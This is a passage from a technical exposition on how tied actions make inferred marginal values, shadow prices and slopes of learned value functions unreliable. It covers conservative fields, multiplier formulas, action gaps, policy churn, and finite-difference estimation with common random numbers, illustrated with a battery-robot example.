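This function equals tanh(z), which has a slope of 1 at z = 0, but the chain rule with the same convention gives 2. Using the JAX library to differentiate the solution of an equation built from this function gave an inconsistent derivative at the origin.

Such errors do little damage in training, and the theory of conservative fields explains why. A conservative field for a function f assigns a set of slopes D(x) to each point x. (The sets must be nonempty and must not grow without limit near any point, and the limit of a sequence of members has to be a member too.) Its defining property concerns paths. If x(t) moves along any absolutely continuous path, then at almost every time t

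rate of change of f(x(t)) = v · (rate of change of x(t)), for every v in D(x(t))

For the battery robot, we can add −1 to the set of slopes at m = 2 and still have a conservative field. If the charge passes through 2, it is there only for an instant, which the definition ignores. If the charge stays at 2 for a while, its rate of change is zero, so any slope gives the correct answer.

The condition is harder to satisfy with two variables, such as charge and the weight w, because a path can run along an indifference boundary. The gradient of either tied job satisfies the condition there, but a program that returned mixed pairs like (1, 6) all along the boundary would not.

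Backpropagation, the form of automatic differentiation used to train neural networks, returns a member of a conservative field for any program built from a wide class of ordinary operations. Bolte, Le and colleagues also show that if the sets in a conservative field are convex, they contain Clarke's generalised gradient at every point and only the ordinary gradient at almost every point. The extra slopes are therefore rare, but an analyst who differentiates at a tie can get one.

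### The multiplier formula without a unique solution

The same theory applies to multipliers in nonlinear problems. Let f(θ) be the lowest value of F(x, θ) over all decisions x that satisfy G(x, θ) ≤ 0 and H(x, θ) = 0, where θ is a parameter such as a budget. Suppose a solver has found a best decision x\* with multipliers λ\* and μ\* on the two sets of constraints. The multiplier formula holds all three fixed and differentiates with respect to θ alone:

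slope = ∂F/∂θ + λ\* · ∂G/∂θ + μ\* · ∂H/∂θ

In the idling and working example, b appears only in the budget constraint, so the formula gives that constraint's multiplier (with a minus sign if we write the problem as a minimisation).

This formula is known as the adjoint state method. Jean Céa's original justification of it required the decision and its multipliers to be unique and differentiable. Bolte, Pauwels and Traoré (2026), in *The adjoint state method for parametric definable optimization without smoothness or uniqueness*, remove both requirements and prove that the formula's value belongs to a conservative field for f, whichever solution the solver returns.

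Their theorem still requires the functions to be definable, a technical condition that covers polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and most neural networks but excludes functions that oscillate infinitely often. The constraints must also satisfy the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition at every feasible point, which keeps the multipliers bounded. Under this condition, the gradients of the equality constraints are linearly independent, and some direction satisfies those constraints to first order while moving strictly inside every binding inequality. Finally, best decisions must exist and stay within a bounded region when θ changes slightly.

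The formula also takes little computation, because many solvers already calculate the multipliers and there is no need to differentiate through the solver. A larger program can use the result in its own automatic differentiation, and an optimiser can use it as a gradient. But the result is not guaranteed to be a correct price at a particular θ. Bolte and colleagues show that the smallest and largest slopes in the field bound the true rate of change in any direction, but a single member of the field gives no such bound.

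Their Example 2.7 shows how wrong one member can be. The problem is to minimise x₁x₂ subject to

x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ − θ ≤ 0, x₂ + θ ≤ 0

The last two constraints together require x₂ ≤ −|θ|. The product of two numbers that are zero or negative can't be negative, and x₁ = 0 always makes it zero, so f(θ) = 0 for every θ. At θ = 0, however, a solver could return the equally good decision x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0 with a multiplier of 1 on the last constraint and 0 on the others. The formula then gives a slope of 1, although f is constant.

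The slope of 1 applies only to the plan that keeps x₁ at −1. Under that plan, the lowest possible value of x₁x₂ is |θ|, which rises at rate 1 as θ increases from zero. The best value overall doesn't change, because x₁ = 0 is still available and gives x₁x₂ = 0. With the multiplier on the second constraint instead, the formula would give −1.

As printed, the example doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, because x₁ and x₂ can be arbitrarily large negative numbers and still be optimal. Requiring both to be at least −2 fixes this for θ near zero. The formula can then return any slope from −2 to 2 at θ = 0, but only 0 at nearby values of θ.

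The meaning of the set of multipliers depends on the problem. In a linear programme, the optimal dual solutions are exactly the subgradients of the optimal value as a function of the limits, so the lowest and highest prices are both correct one-sided slopes. In a nonconvex problem, the set of slopes calculated from the multipliers can be much larger than the Clarke subdifferential, so its endpoints are only outer bounds.

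### When one subgradient is enough

An optimiser can often work with a single subgradient. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train policies to minimise cost under the worst case in a set of possible environments. In their model, each transition follows the usual probabilities with probability 1 − R, and otherwise an adversary chooses the next state. The adversary chooses the state with the highest expected future cost, so the expected cost after each action includes the term

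R · max over states s of V(s)

where V(s) is the worst-case expected cost from state s. If two states tie for the highest cost, the total can have a kink as the policy's parameters change.

Wang and Zou's formula for the slope therefore includes a term for what happens after the agent starts in the worst state. At a tie, the program picks one of the tied states. Wang and Zou prove that the result is the ordinary gradient at almost every setting of the parameters, and a Fréchet subgradient (the kind that Neu and Szepesvári used for reward weights) everywhere else. If the policy has a separate parameter for the probability of each action in each state, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the method converges to the best policy.

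The method converges over many steps, whichever tied state is chosen at each one. A shadow price is calculated at a single point, so a report that gives only one subgradient should state which direction of change, if any, it is correct for.

### Computing and reporting a range

For a linear programme, two more linear programmes give the range of valid prices for a resource. In Strum's example, the best profit is 88, so for the third resource we find the smallest and largest y₃ subject to

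3y₁ + 3y₂ + y₃ ≥ 2
y₁ + 4y₂ + 2y₃ ≥ 3
48y₁ + 120y₂ + 56y₃ = 88

with all prices at least zero. The first two lines are the dual's own constraints, and the third keeps only its optimal solutions. The results are 0.5 and 1.4. For a package deal, we minimise or maximise the total price of the package instead of y₃. There is no need to list every optimal dual solution, which could take a very long time in a large problem.

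Ho thought this approach too cumbersome for the software of his day. He suggested either increasing the limit step by step until the solution changes or solving the problem again after a small change. He also built a more efficient version into his own code. His test with allowable increases and decreases can save work because only the prices that fail it need further calculation.

Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, study the same kind of second programme for any weighted combination of variables. They show that a small change in the data can make its result jump, but that the result varies continuously if the programme also accepts solutions within a small tolerance of the optimum. They prove this in detail for decisions when costs change, and the corresponding result holds for dual prices when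 limits change.

Such a tolerance would help an analyst find a tie just beyond the current budget. With b = 0.999 in the example of idling and working, the only exact multiplier is 10. If we accept any λ for which g(λ) is within 0.01 of its minimum, the accepted values range from 0 to about 10.01. At b = 0.99, they range from 9 to about 10.01. The wide range at 0.999 shows that the price of 10 may not hold after a tiny increase in the budget. The analyst should report the tolerance too, because a larger one widens the range.

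A useful report gives the price for a gain, the price for a loss, and the range over which each applies. For Strum's third resource, the first four extra units are worth 0.5 each and any more are worth nothing, while each of the first 40 units lost reduces profit by 1.4. The report should also state which costs the model has already deducted. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* explains that a shadow price is the most a buyer should pay on top of those costs. If the profit figures already deduct 4 for each unit of the third resource, the firm can pay up to 4.5 for another one.

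For a nonconvex problem, the corresponding calculation takes the smallest and largest slopes over all the best decisions and all their multipliers. This can require a lot of computation, and Example 2.7 shows that the range can be far too wide. An analyst with only one solution from the solver can claim only that the result is one member of a conservative field.

For a policy that can't randomise, even an exact range of multipliers can be the wrong thing to report. With b = 0.6 the range contains only 10, but the deterministic agent gets nothing from another 0.1 of budget. It is more useful to know that the agent needs another 0.4 before it gains anything, and that this would be worth 10 in total.

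## Why can a small perturbation flip an inferred marginal value?

A learned policy compares estimated action values. When two actions are nearly tied, a small error in one estimate can change which action scores highest, and therefore the slope an analyst infers.

Suppose the battery robot has learned its scores from experience. Its score for the short job is correct, but its score for the long job is 0.2 too low at every level of charge, so it is 3m − 0.2 instead of 3m. The scores tie when

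4 + m = 3m − 0.2, which gives m = 2.1

At m = 2.05, the long job is worth 6.15 and the short job 6.05, but the robot scores the long job at 5.95 and does the short one. An analyst who infers the marginal value of charge from the slope of the chosen job's score gets 1, instead of the 3 that correct scores would give. An error of about 3 percent in one score therefore reduces the inferred marginal value by two thirds.

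| Charge m | Job on true scores | Job on learned scores | Correct reading | Actual reading | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | short | short | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.05 | long | short | 3 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2.09 | long | short | 3 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 2.15 | long | long | 3 | 3 | 0 |

As with the faulty scores in the first section, the value that the robot earns jumps at the new tie by the size of the error, here from 6.1 to 6.3. This jump of 0.2 makes up for what the readings miss, because between m = 2 and m = 2.1 they are too low by 2 over a distance of 0.1. (What an analyst sees by comparing earnings on either side of the jump depends on the step size, which the next section covers.)

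### How wide is the affected region?

The long job is really better than the short one by 3m − (4 + m), or 2(m − 2). If the learned difference is off by e, the scores tie where 2(m − 2) + e = 0, so m = 2 − e/2. The 2 in the denominator is the difference between the jobs' slopes. In general, the tie moves by

error in the score difference / difference in slopes

If each of the two scores can be off by up to ε, their difference can be off by up to 2ε. With ε = 0.2, the robot's tie can be anywhere from m = 1.8 to m = 2.2. This range is exact if the scores are straight lines in m, and correct to first order if they are curves.

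When the slopes are similar, the inferred marginal value is wrong over a wider region, but the error is smaller. Suppose the robot's other option were worth 3.8 + 1.1m instead of 3m. It would still tie with the short job at m = 2, but scoring it 0.2 too low would move the tie to m = 4. Between 2 and 4, the inferred marginal value would be 1 instead of 1.1. The width of the region times the error in the marginal value is 0.2 in both cases, the same as the error in the score.

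A small score error therefore changes an average over many states much less than it can change the reading at a single state. If the charge is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, the original robot's average reading is 1.95 instead of 2. With the option worth 3.8 + 1.1m, the average is 1 instead of 1.05. Both averages are off by 0.05, which is the score error divided by the length of the range.

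A neural network's errors usually vary from state to state. If the error in the score difference varies between −0.2 and 0.2, the learned scores can cross several times, and the inferred marginal value switches between 1 and 3 at each crossing. All the crossings still lie between m = 1.9 and m = 2.1, because anywhere else the true difference is too large for the error to reverse its sign.

### What a large action gap guarantees

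The action gap is the difference between the best and second-best action values in a state. If every score is within ε of its true value, the best action's score is at least its true value minus ε, and every other action's score is at most its true value plus ε. The best action therefore keeps the highest score if the gap exceeds 2ε. For the robot with ε = 0.2, the gap exceeds 0.4 when m is below 1.8 or above 2.2.

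An analyst doesn't know the true gap but can check the learned one. If the highest learned score beats all the others by more than 2ε, that action is the true best. The robot passes this test at m = 3, where the learned scores are 7 and 8.8, but fails it at m = 2.05, where they are 6.05 and 5.95. The test can be too strict, because an error that affects both scores equally doesn't change the choice. It also requires an error bound ε that holds in the particular state, whereas training reports usually give an average error over many states.

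In a longer task, the gap must be large enough in every state the policy later reaches, because a change in a later action can also change the current slope. In the retirement model, for example, a change in the worker's later retirement date made her marginal value of wealth jump in period T − 2, even though she kept working in that period.

When the gap is too small, the robot may choose the wrong job, but it can't lose much. The chosen action has at least as high a score as the best action. Its true value is at most ε below its own score, and the best action's true value is at most ε above its score, so the loss is at most 2ε. If the agent makes such a choice at every step, and ε bounds the errors in the optimal action values, the discounted losses add up to at most

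2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this is 4. The robot makes only one choice and only one of its scores is wrong, so it never loses more than 0.2.

Performance is therefore a poor check on marginal values. At m = 2.05 the robot achieves 98 percent of the best attainable value, but its inferred marginal value is a third of the correct one. An engineer who looked only at performance would have little reason to retrain it.

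### Why accurate values can have inaccurate slopes

The robot's forecast of its own value is the higher of its two learned scores. This forecast is never more than 0.2 from the best attainable value, but its slope is wrong by 2 between m = 2 and m = 2.1. If more training cuts the score error to 0.002, this interval shrinks to a width of 0.001, but the slope inside it is still wrong by 2. So tightening the bound on the value error doesn't reduce the largest possible slope error.

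At any fixed charge other than 2, the reading becomes correct once the score error is small enough. The closer the charge is to the tie, the smaller the error has to be. It has to be below 0.1 at m = 2.05 and below 0.002 at m = 2.001.

A learned score can also have the wrong slope even when the chosen action stays the same. Suppose the long job's score is off by 0.01 × sin(500m). This error never exceeds 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 5. A large action gap ensures only that small score errors don't change which job is chosen, so an analyst who differentiates a network needs separate evidence that its slopes are right.

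This problem affects controllers that choose actions using the slope of a learned value function. In *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) estimate the slope from the network's outputs a distance h on either side of a point. If the outputs can be wrong by ξ, the slope in each direction can be wrong by ξ/h, so a finer grid increases the possible slope error. They prove that their method converges under one set of conditions that requires the value error to shrink faster than h².

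They also compared two ways of training such a controller to cross a disk with five holes and stop near a target. One minimised the network's residual, which measures how far its values are from satisfying the equation linking the cost at each point to the costs nearby. The other fitted the network to costs computed on a 341 by 341 grid. They trained three controllers each way, using the same random seeds for both, and tested them from 200 starting points.

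| Training method | Final residual | Largest value error | Starts that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.018 to 0.023 | 0.057 to 0.070 | 0, 67 and 0 |
| Grid | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.015 to 0.022 | 200, 200 and 200 |

The controllers with the smaller residuals did far worse. When they failed, they usually stopped about 0.18 to 0.21 from the target, just outside the required 0.15. The table doesn't include slope errors, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from them. But it shows that a low training error is weak evidence about how a controller that relies on slopes will behave. One seed had 67 successes and the other two had none, so a single run isn't enough to draw conclusions from.

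### Two greedy policies for one value function

Kim, Jang and Kim give an example in which two policies are exactly greedy for the same value function but have different costs. We can describe it as a corridor with three cells, where an agent incurs a cost at each step and gives the next step's costs half weight. Under its current policy, the total cost is 4 from the left cell, 4 from the middle and 6 from the right.

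From the middle, going left costs 1 now plus half of 4, and going right costs nothing now plus half of 6. Both come to 3, so a greedy policy can go either way. But the greedy policies also differ from the old one in the end cells, where they leave the corridor at a cost of 1 on the left or 2 on the right. Going left from the middle therefore costs 1.5 in total, and going right costs 1.

The scores were exact for the old policy, but they couldn't reflect the improvements at the ends. The choice at the tie also changes the marginal values. If the penalty for leaving on the left rose slightly, an agent starting from the middle cell would incur half the increase if it went left and none if it went right.

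If the scores are the optimal action values and γ is below 1, every greedy policy is optimal. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, show that a greedy policy can be suboptimal without discounting, the setting in which many developers train language models. In one of their examples, an agent can either stay where it is or move on and collect a reward of 1. Staying earns nothing but leaves the reward available, so both actions have an optimal value of 1. A policy that always stays is therefore greedy for the exact optimal values, but it never collects the reward.

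The marginal value of making that reward larger is 1 for an agent that moves and 0 for one that always stays. A discount factor of 0.99 breaks the tie, because waiting one step is then worth only 0.99. But the action gap is only 0.01, so score errors above 0.005 could still change which action the agent chooses.

Their other example perturbs the policy itself. An agent that stays in its starting state forever receives 0 reward, but leaving gives a reward of −1. If the agent leaves with any positive probability at each step, even one in a million, it is certain to leave eventually, and its value is −1. Lee and Ryu prove that such jumps can occur only at policies that give some action a probability of exactly zero, as every deterministic policy does when more than one action is available.

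### One training step can be enough

Suppose the robot scores the long job as θm, and has correctly learned that θ is 3. It then does the long job at m = 4 and earns 11.5 instead of 12, perhaps because the floor was slippery. The training program corrects θ by gradient descent with a step size of 0.05, so θ changes by

0.05 × (−0.5) × 4 = −0.1

The long job's score at m = 2.05 falls from 6.15 to about 5.95, below the short job's 6.05. The reading there therefore drops from 3 to 1, even though the new data came from a state with almost twice the charge. At m = 3, where the robot still does the long job, the same update lowers the reading only from 3 to 2.9.

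*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) defines churn as the change in a network's outputs for inputs that were not in the latest training batch. To first order, an update changes the score in another state by the product of the step size, the error on the training example, and the kernel, which measures how strongly the two states share parameters. For the robot, the kernel is 4 × 2.05 = 8.2, and 0.05 × (−0.5) × 8.2 gives the fall of about 0.2.

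They describe a cycle of churn in which an update changes scores and actions outside the batch, and the next update is biased because it uses them. They point out that the change in a score's slope equals the slope of the change in the score. Their slopes are with respect to a continuous action, but the same is true for charge. An update that changes the scores by a small amount can therefore change the slopes a lot if that amount varies quickly from state to state.

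The remedy adds a second batch of data and penalises changes in the network's outputs on it. In experiments on simple games and simulated robots, this reduced churn and improved learning. It would help an analyst who wants stable readings between updates, but a stable reading can still be wrong. For example, a robot with a constant score error of 0.2 would keep giving a reading of 1 at m = 2.05.

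The greedy action changes more often than even specialists expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained DoubleDQN and R2D2 agents on 15 Atari games with three random seeds. Each agent keeps an older copy of its network. When the copy was exactly one update old, they compared the two networks' greedy actions in states drawn from the agent's stored experience. A single update changed the greedy action in about 9 percent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 percent for R2D2.

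More than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, estimated how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10 percent of states. Their median answer was 1,000. At the measured rate of about 10 percent of states per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times per state.

Most of this churn didn't make the agents play better. In Pong, the greedy action was still changing in about 5 percent of states per update after the agent's performance had levelled off. A marginal value read from the final network may therefore depend on exactly when the engineer stopped training.

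To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues varied the training setup. Churn stayed high when they fixed the training data, and also when they trained the network on actual returns instead of its own estimates. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear one, and also fell when they used Advantage Learning, which widens the action gap by lowering the scores of actions that aren't the best. The Advantage Learning result fits the 2ε condition, but an analyst can't use the method to pass the test. The lowered scores no longer estimate the actions' true values, so ε grows along with the gap.

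Both agents are old designs, and newer ones may have very different rates. The experiment also counts changes of action, but a marginal value changes only if the new action has a different slope. Schaul and colleagues found that most of the changes were between actions with different effects, but this doesn't show how much the slopes differed.

### When the reward changes slightly

Changing the reward can have the same effect as an error in the scores. As the first section mentioned, Xu showed that an arbitrarily small change to the reward can flip the choice between tied actions. Xu assumes a discount factor below 1, transition probabilities that vary continuously, compact sets of states and actions (finite sets are always compact), and a finite number of tied actions.

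In the proof, Xu adds a small amount ε to the value of the unchosen action in the state with the tie, leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged, and calculates which rewards would make the new values optimal. Those rewards differ from the original ones by at most (1 + γ)ε, but the unchosen action is now strictly the best, however small ε is.

He also proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward wherever the best action is unique in every state, both for the current reward and for all rewards close to it. With a finite list of actions, this means that a small enough change has no effect on the choice in a given state. Combining the action-gap condition with Xu's bound on action values shows how small it has to be. If no reward changes by more than δ, the greedy action stays the same wherever the gap exceeds

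2δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the gap must exceed 0.2. So only an exact tie is vulnerable to arbitrarily small changes.

Xu argues that exact ties are common in language models because developers often reward only a correct final answer, which a model can reach in many ways. He discusses a training method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and deducts 0.0003 for each token the answer is over or under a target length. Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens and the model can give a correct answer in either 1,000 or 1,500. With no deduction, the two answers tie. Any positive deduction makes the shorter answer better, and at 0.0003 per token its reward is 0.15 higher.

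At the tie, the marginal value of the deduction's weight is 0 for the shorter answer and −500 for the longer one, so the value an analyst infers depends on which answer the model gives. In this case the developers want the flip, because it lets them control length without giving up correct answers.

Xu also trained a model with 72 billion parameters on three kinds of prompt, each with its own reward model. Slightly modifying the safety reward model greatly changed the results on several safety and human-values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also had a large effect. We would expect this if the policy were close to many ties. However, Xu compares single trained models, and two runs with identical rewards would also differ somewhat. Repeated runs with each reward model would be needed to separate the reward model's effect from this variation.

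Rounding can change a choice even when nobody alters the model. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a score. This affects the choice only if the gap between the two highest scores is smaller than the rounding change. But when a language model that always picks the highest-scoring token picks a different one, all its later choices depend on the new text, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt can produce quite different answers.

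### Are most states far from a tie?

The flips described above happen near a tie, and most states may be far from one. If the robot's charge is spread evenly between 0 and 4, only 2.5 percent of its states lie between m = 2 and m = 2.1, where the reading is wrong. The stricter test, which requires a gap of more than 0.4, fails in only 10 percent of all states.

*The Local Optimality of Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* similarly describes points where the policy's value isn't differentiable as "hopefully rare in state space in most problems". It gives no count, and how common they are probably varies a lot between problems.

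The churn measurements suggest that near-ties were common in the Atari agents. An update can change the greedy action only if it changes the difference between two actions' scores by at least the existing gap. So in about 9 percent of states, DoubleDQN's gap was no larger than the change a single update made to it.

Many of those near-ties may be harmless, however, because one frame's action in a video game often makes hardly any difference. If two actions have nearly equal values across a range of states, their average slopes over that range are nearly equal too, and swapping them barely changes the marginal value. The robot's tie is harmful because the jobs have equal values at m = 2 but differ by 2 at m = 3. To tell the two cases apart, we need the difference in slopes as well as the gap in values. Dividing the gap by the slope difference gives the approximate distance to the tie.

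A state with many variables can be close to a tie between two actions even if reaching the tie by changing any single variable would take a large change. DoubleDQN's input is an image of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. Suppose changing any one pixel by one unit changes the gap between two actions' values by 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that shrinks the gap then shrinks it by about 0.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change the gap by less than 0.01. The chosen action is therefore much more robust to random noise than to changes designed to flip it.

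The states the policy visits also matter. In an earlier example, the robot's charge ended up alternating between 1.9 and 2.2, where the true gaps are 0.2 and 0.4. Neither gap exceeds 0.4, so every visit fails the test that 90 percent of evenly spread states pass.

Testing the reply for a real policy would require measurements in the states the policy visits. An engineer could run a simulator many times from the same state, starting with each of the two highest-scoring actions and following the policy from there. The average returns would show the true gap between the actions and how far off the learned difference is. Repeating this at slightly different levels of the resource would show whether the actions' slopes also differ.

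The engineer should also train the policy several times and compare the marginal values. Suppose five training runs produce robots with errors of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the score difference, so their ties are at m = 2.1, 2.05, 2, 1.95 and 1.9. At m = 3, all five give a marginal value of 3. At m = 2.03, two give 1 and three give 3. The average is 2.2, which isn't the marginal value of charge for any of the five robots, so the engineer should report the separate values and not just a mean with an error bar.

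## When does a finite difference give a usable marginal value?

An analyst who distrusts the slope of a learned score can measure a marginal value directly, by changing the robot's charge a little and seeing how much its earnings change. The change in earnings divided by the change in charge is a finite difference. If F(m) is the value at charge m and h is the size of the step, the usual versions are

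forward difference = [F(m + h) − F(m)] / h

backward difference = [F(m) − F(m − h)] / h

central difference = [F(m + h) − F(m − h)] / (2h)

The central difference is the average of the forward and backward differences. If F is smooth, all three approach its slope as h shrinks. The central difference is usually the most accurate, because its error shrinks with h² instead of h.

### Steps that cross a kink or a jump

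If F is continuous but has kinks, the integral formula still holds, so a finite difference is the average marginal value over the step. For the battery robot with correct scores at m = 2.05, the central difference with h = 0.01 is (6.18 − 6.12)/0.02 = 3. With h = 0.5, it is (7.65 − 5.55)/1 = 2.1, because the slope is 1 below the tie and 45 percent of the interval lies there.

Both figures are correct averages, but 2.1 is the wrong marginal value to use for most trades. This robot gains 3 per unit from half a unit more charge and loses 1.2 per unit from half a unit less. The central difference averages the gain and the loss, but a real trade normally involves only one of them.

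At m = 2, the forward difference is 3 and the backward difference is 1, so the derivative doesn't exist. The central difference is 2 for every step up to two units, so an analyst who checks only that value while shrinking the step may conclude that the derivative does exist.

A jump is worse. The robot that scores the long job 0.2 too low changes jobs at m = 2.1, where its earnings rise abruptly from 6.1 to 6.3. The central difference there is

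2 + 0.1/h

The 2 is the average of the slopes on either side of the jump, and 0.1/h is the jump of 0.2 divided by the width of the interval, 2h. Their sum is 12 when h = 0.01 and 102 when h = 0.001. Shrinking the step makes the estimate worse because it grows without bound.

| Step h | Best attainable value, at m = 2.05 | Value earned on wrong scores, at m = 2.05 | Value earned on wrong scores, at m = 2.1 |
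|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1 | 102 |

Unlike the estimate of 102, the steady 1 at m = 2.05 doesn't look suspicious. It is the exact slope of the robot's earnings there, but another 0.05 units of charge would take the robot to a jump worth 0.2. With the larger steps, the estimates at m = 2.05 are the same for the robot with wrong scores as for the robot with correct ones, because both pick the right job at each end of the interval. A large step can therefore hide a small error in the switching point, which is often what the analyst wants.

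To check for a jump, we can look at the change in earnings before dividing by the step. Across m = 2.1, the change is 0.24 for h = 0.01 and 0.204 for h = 0.001, so it approaches 0.2, not zero, as h shrinks. A useful report therefore gives a gain of 0.2 on crossing 2.1 and no slope.

The central difference also depends on whether F is computed from what the robot earns or from what it forecasts. The forecast has a kink but no jump at 2.1, so its central difference there is 2 for any small step.

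### Three experiments with different answers

Suppose the robot with wrong scores has 2.05 units of charge and we give it another 0.1. The value of the extra charge depends on what else we allow to change.

| Experiment | Earnings before and after | Gain per unit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the actions fixed | 6.05, 6.15 | 1 | What is more charge worth to the plan the robot is already following? |
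| Let the trained policy choose again | 6.05, 6.45 | 4 | What would this robot, as it stands, earn from more charge? |
| Retrain at each level of charge | 6.15, 6.45 | 3 | What is more charge worth to an owner who will adapt the robot to it? |

Holding the actions fixed means doing the short job with the extra charge or, in a longer task, replaying the recorded actions. For an optimal policy away from a tie, the envelope theorem guarantees that a small step then gives the right marginal value. Holding the actions fixed is also correct if the charge arrives after the robot has committed to its actions. But it leaves out any gain from switching jobs, however large the step.

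When the trained policy chooses again, the finite difference includes the jump. The result, 4, is higher than either job's slope because the extra charge also corrects a mistake the robot was making at 2.05. An owner deciding whether to buy charge for this particular robot should use that figure.

The last row assumes that retraining corrects the scores. The engineer has to retrain at both levels of charge. Comparing a retrained robot at 2.15 with the old one at 2.05 would give 4 per unit and credit the charge with 0.1 of reward that came from better training.

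Retraining also adds noise. At m = 2.05, a training run that ends with correct scores earns 0.1 more than one that ends with this robot's error, and over a step of 0.1 that chance difference looks like a marginal value of 1. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) compares training the two versions independently with training them in pairs that share a random seed, which fixes the initial conditions, the randomness of the environment and the noise in learning. Pairing reduces the variance if the two runs stay similar. Schaul and colleagues found that a single update to a deep network can change the greedy action in nearly a tenth of states, so paired runs may still diverge, and an engineer still needs several pairs.

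### How noise limits the step

Returns usually vary from one rollout (one simulated run of the policy) to the next. Suppose they have variance σ², and we average n independent rollouts at m + h and another n at m − h. Each average has variance σ²/n, so their difference has variance 2σ²/n. Dividing the difference by 2h divides its variance by 4h², which leaves

variance of the central difference = σ²/(2nh²)

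Halving the step h quadruples the number of rollouts needed for the same precision. With σ = 1, a standard error of 0.1 requires 200 rollouts per side at h = 0.5, 5,000 at h = 0.1 and 500,000 at h = 0.01.

For a smooth function, one step size h best balances bias against variance. If the central difference has a bias of about Ch², its mean squared error is C²h⁴ + σ²/(2nh²), which is smallest when h⁶ = σ²/(4nC²). The best step shrinks only as n^(-1/6), so halving it requires 64 times as many rollouts.

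The battery robot doesn't fit this formula because its value has no curvature. At m = 2.05, the central difference of the best attainable value has no bias for h up to 0.05, the distance to the tie. Beyond that, the bias is 1 − 0.05/h, which reaches 0.5 at h = 0.1. So the best step for measuring the local slope is about 0.05, but an analyst would have to know where the tie is to choose it.

Automatic rules for choosing the step also assume smoothness. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) uses a bisection search to balance the error from a large step against the error from noise. It also describes an older rule, which keeps shrinking the step as long as successive central differences get closer together. Around the jump at m = 2.1, steps of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 give central differences of 2.25, 2.5, 3 and 4. The gaps between them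 double, so the rule would stop at once, just as it would if noise were the cause. Using more rollouts would distinguish the two causes, because averaging reduces the noise but not the jump.

### Sharing random numbers between the two sides

Common random numbers are the standard way to reduce the noise. Both sides of the comparison use the same random draws, so that each pair of rollouts has the same weather, the same arrivals and so on. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, start from the identity

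Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If the two returns have the same variance and a correlation of 0.99 when they share draws, the variance of their difference is a hundredth of what it would be with independent draws.

How much shared draws help at small steps depends on how smoothly each run's output responds to the change. Glasserman and Yao prove that with independent draws, the variance of X − Y need not shrink as h goes to zero. With shared draws, it goes to zero if the output of almost every run is continuous at the starting point. If every run's output is Lipschitz over a fixed range, with a constant that isn't too variable, the variance of X − Y shrinks as fast as h², so the variance of the finite difference stays bounded however small the step.

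A greedy policy breaks the Lipschitz condition at every switch. Suppose the temperature spreads the robot's charge evenly between 1.6 and 2.6, and the robot still switches at 2.1. We simulate pairs of robots at the same temperature, one with 0.01 more charge and the other with 0.01 less. In 98 percent of pairs, both robots do the same job and the central difference is exactly 1 or 3. In the other 2 percent, they do different jobs and the central difference is between 11 and 13. The average over all pairs is 2.2, and the 2 percent contribute 0.24 of it.

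| Step h | Variance per pair, independent draws | Variance per pair, shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2,300 | about 3 |
| 0.001 | about 230,000 | about 21 |

Shared draws greatly reduce the variance of a finite difference, but it still grows roughly in proportion to 1/h once the step h is small. This is the usual rate when the output can jump. *Stochastic Programming with Probability* (2007) derives it for the probability of an event, where each run's output is 0 or 1, and *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) attributes many spurious results in reliability engineering to this growth in variance.

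The spurious results can look precise. With h = 0.001, only 0.2 percent of pairs branch, so a sample of 100 pairs has an 82 percent chance of containing none. The analyst would then report about 2 instead of 2.2, with a standard error that doesn't reflect the missing branches. As *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (2022) explains, a branch becomes less likely as the step shrinks, but we can't ignore it because its effect stays the same size. Analysts who value financial contracts with yes-or-no payoffs face the same problem. *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* (2018) describes the choice between large simulation errors from small steps and biased answers from large ones.

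In a longer task, a changed action also affects everything after it. If the short job uses one random number and the long job uses three, two robots that were sharing a sequence of random numbers will no longer use the same numbers for the same later events. Glasserman and Yao support the usual remedy of keeping a separate stream of random numbers for each type of event. They also advise analysts to examine what happens when events change order. For a greedy policy, the equivalent is to examine what happens after the action changes.

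Separate streams don't stop the two trajectories from drifting apart. For simulations of chemical reactions, *A finite difference method for estimating second order parameter sensitivities* (2012) makes the trajectories share whole reactions, which often brings them back together after they separate. Sharing reactions isn't always better than sharing random numbers. In one example in *An Efficient Finite Difference Method for Parameter Sensitivities* (2011), a coupling method had much lower variance after time 5 but higher variance before then.

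Shared draws can even increase the variance of the difference. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments on an inventory model where this happened because shared draws made the two outputs negatively correlated. A small pilot run with both shared and independent draws is enough to check for this.

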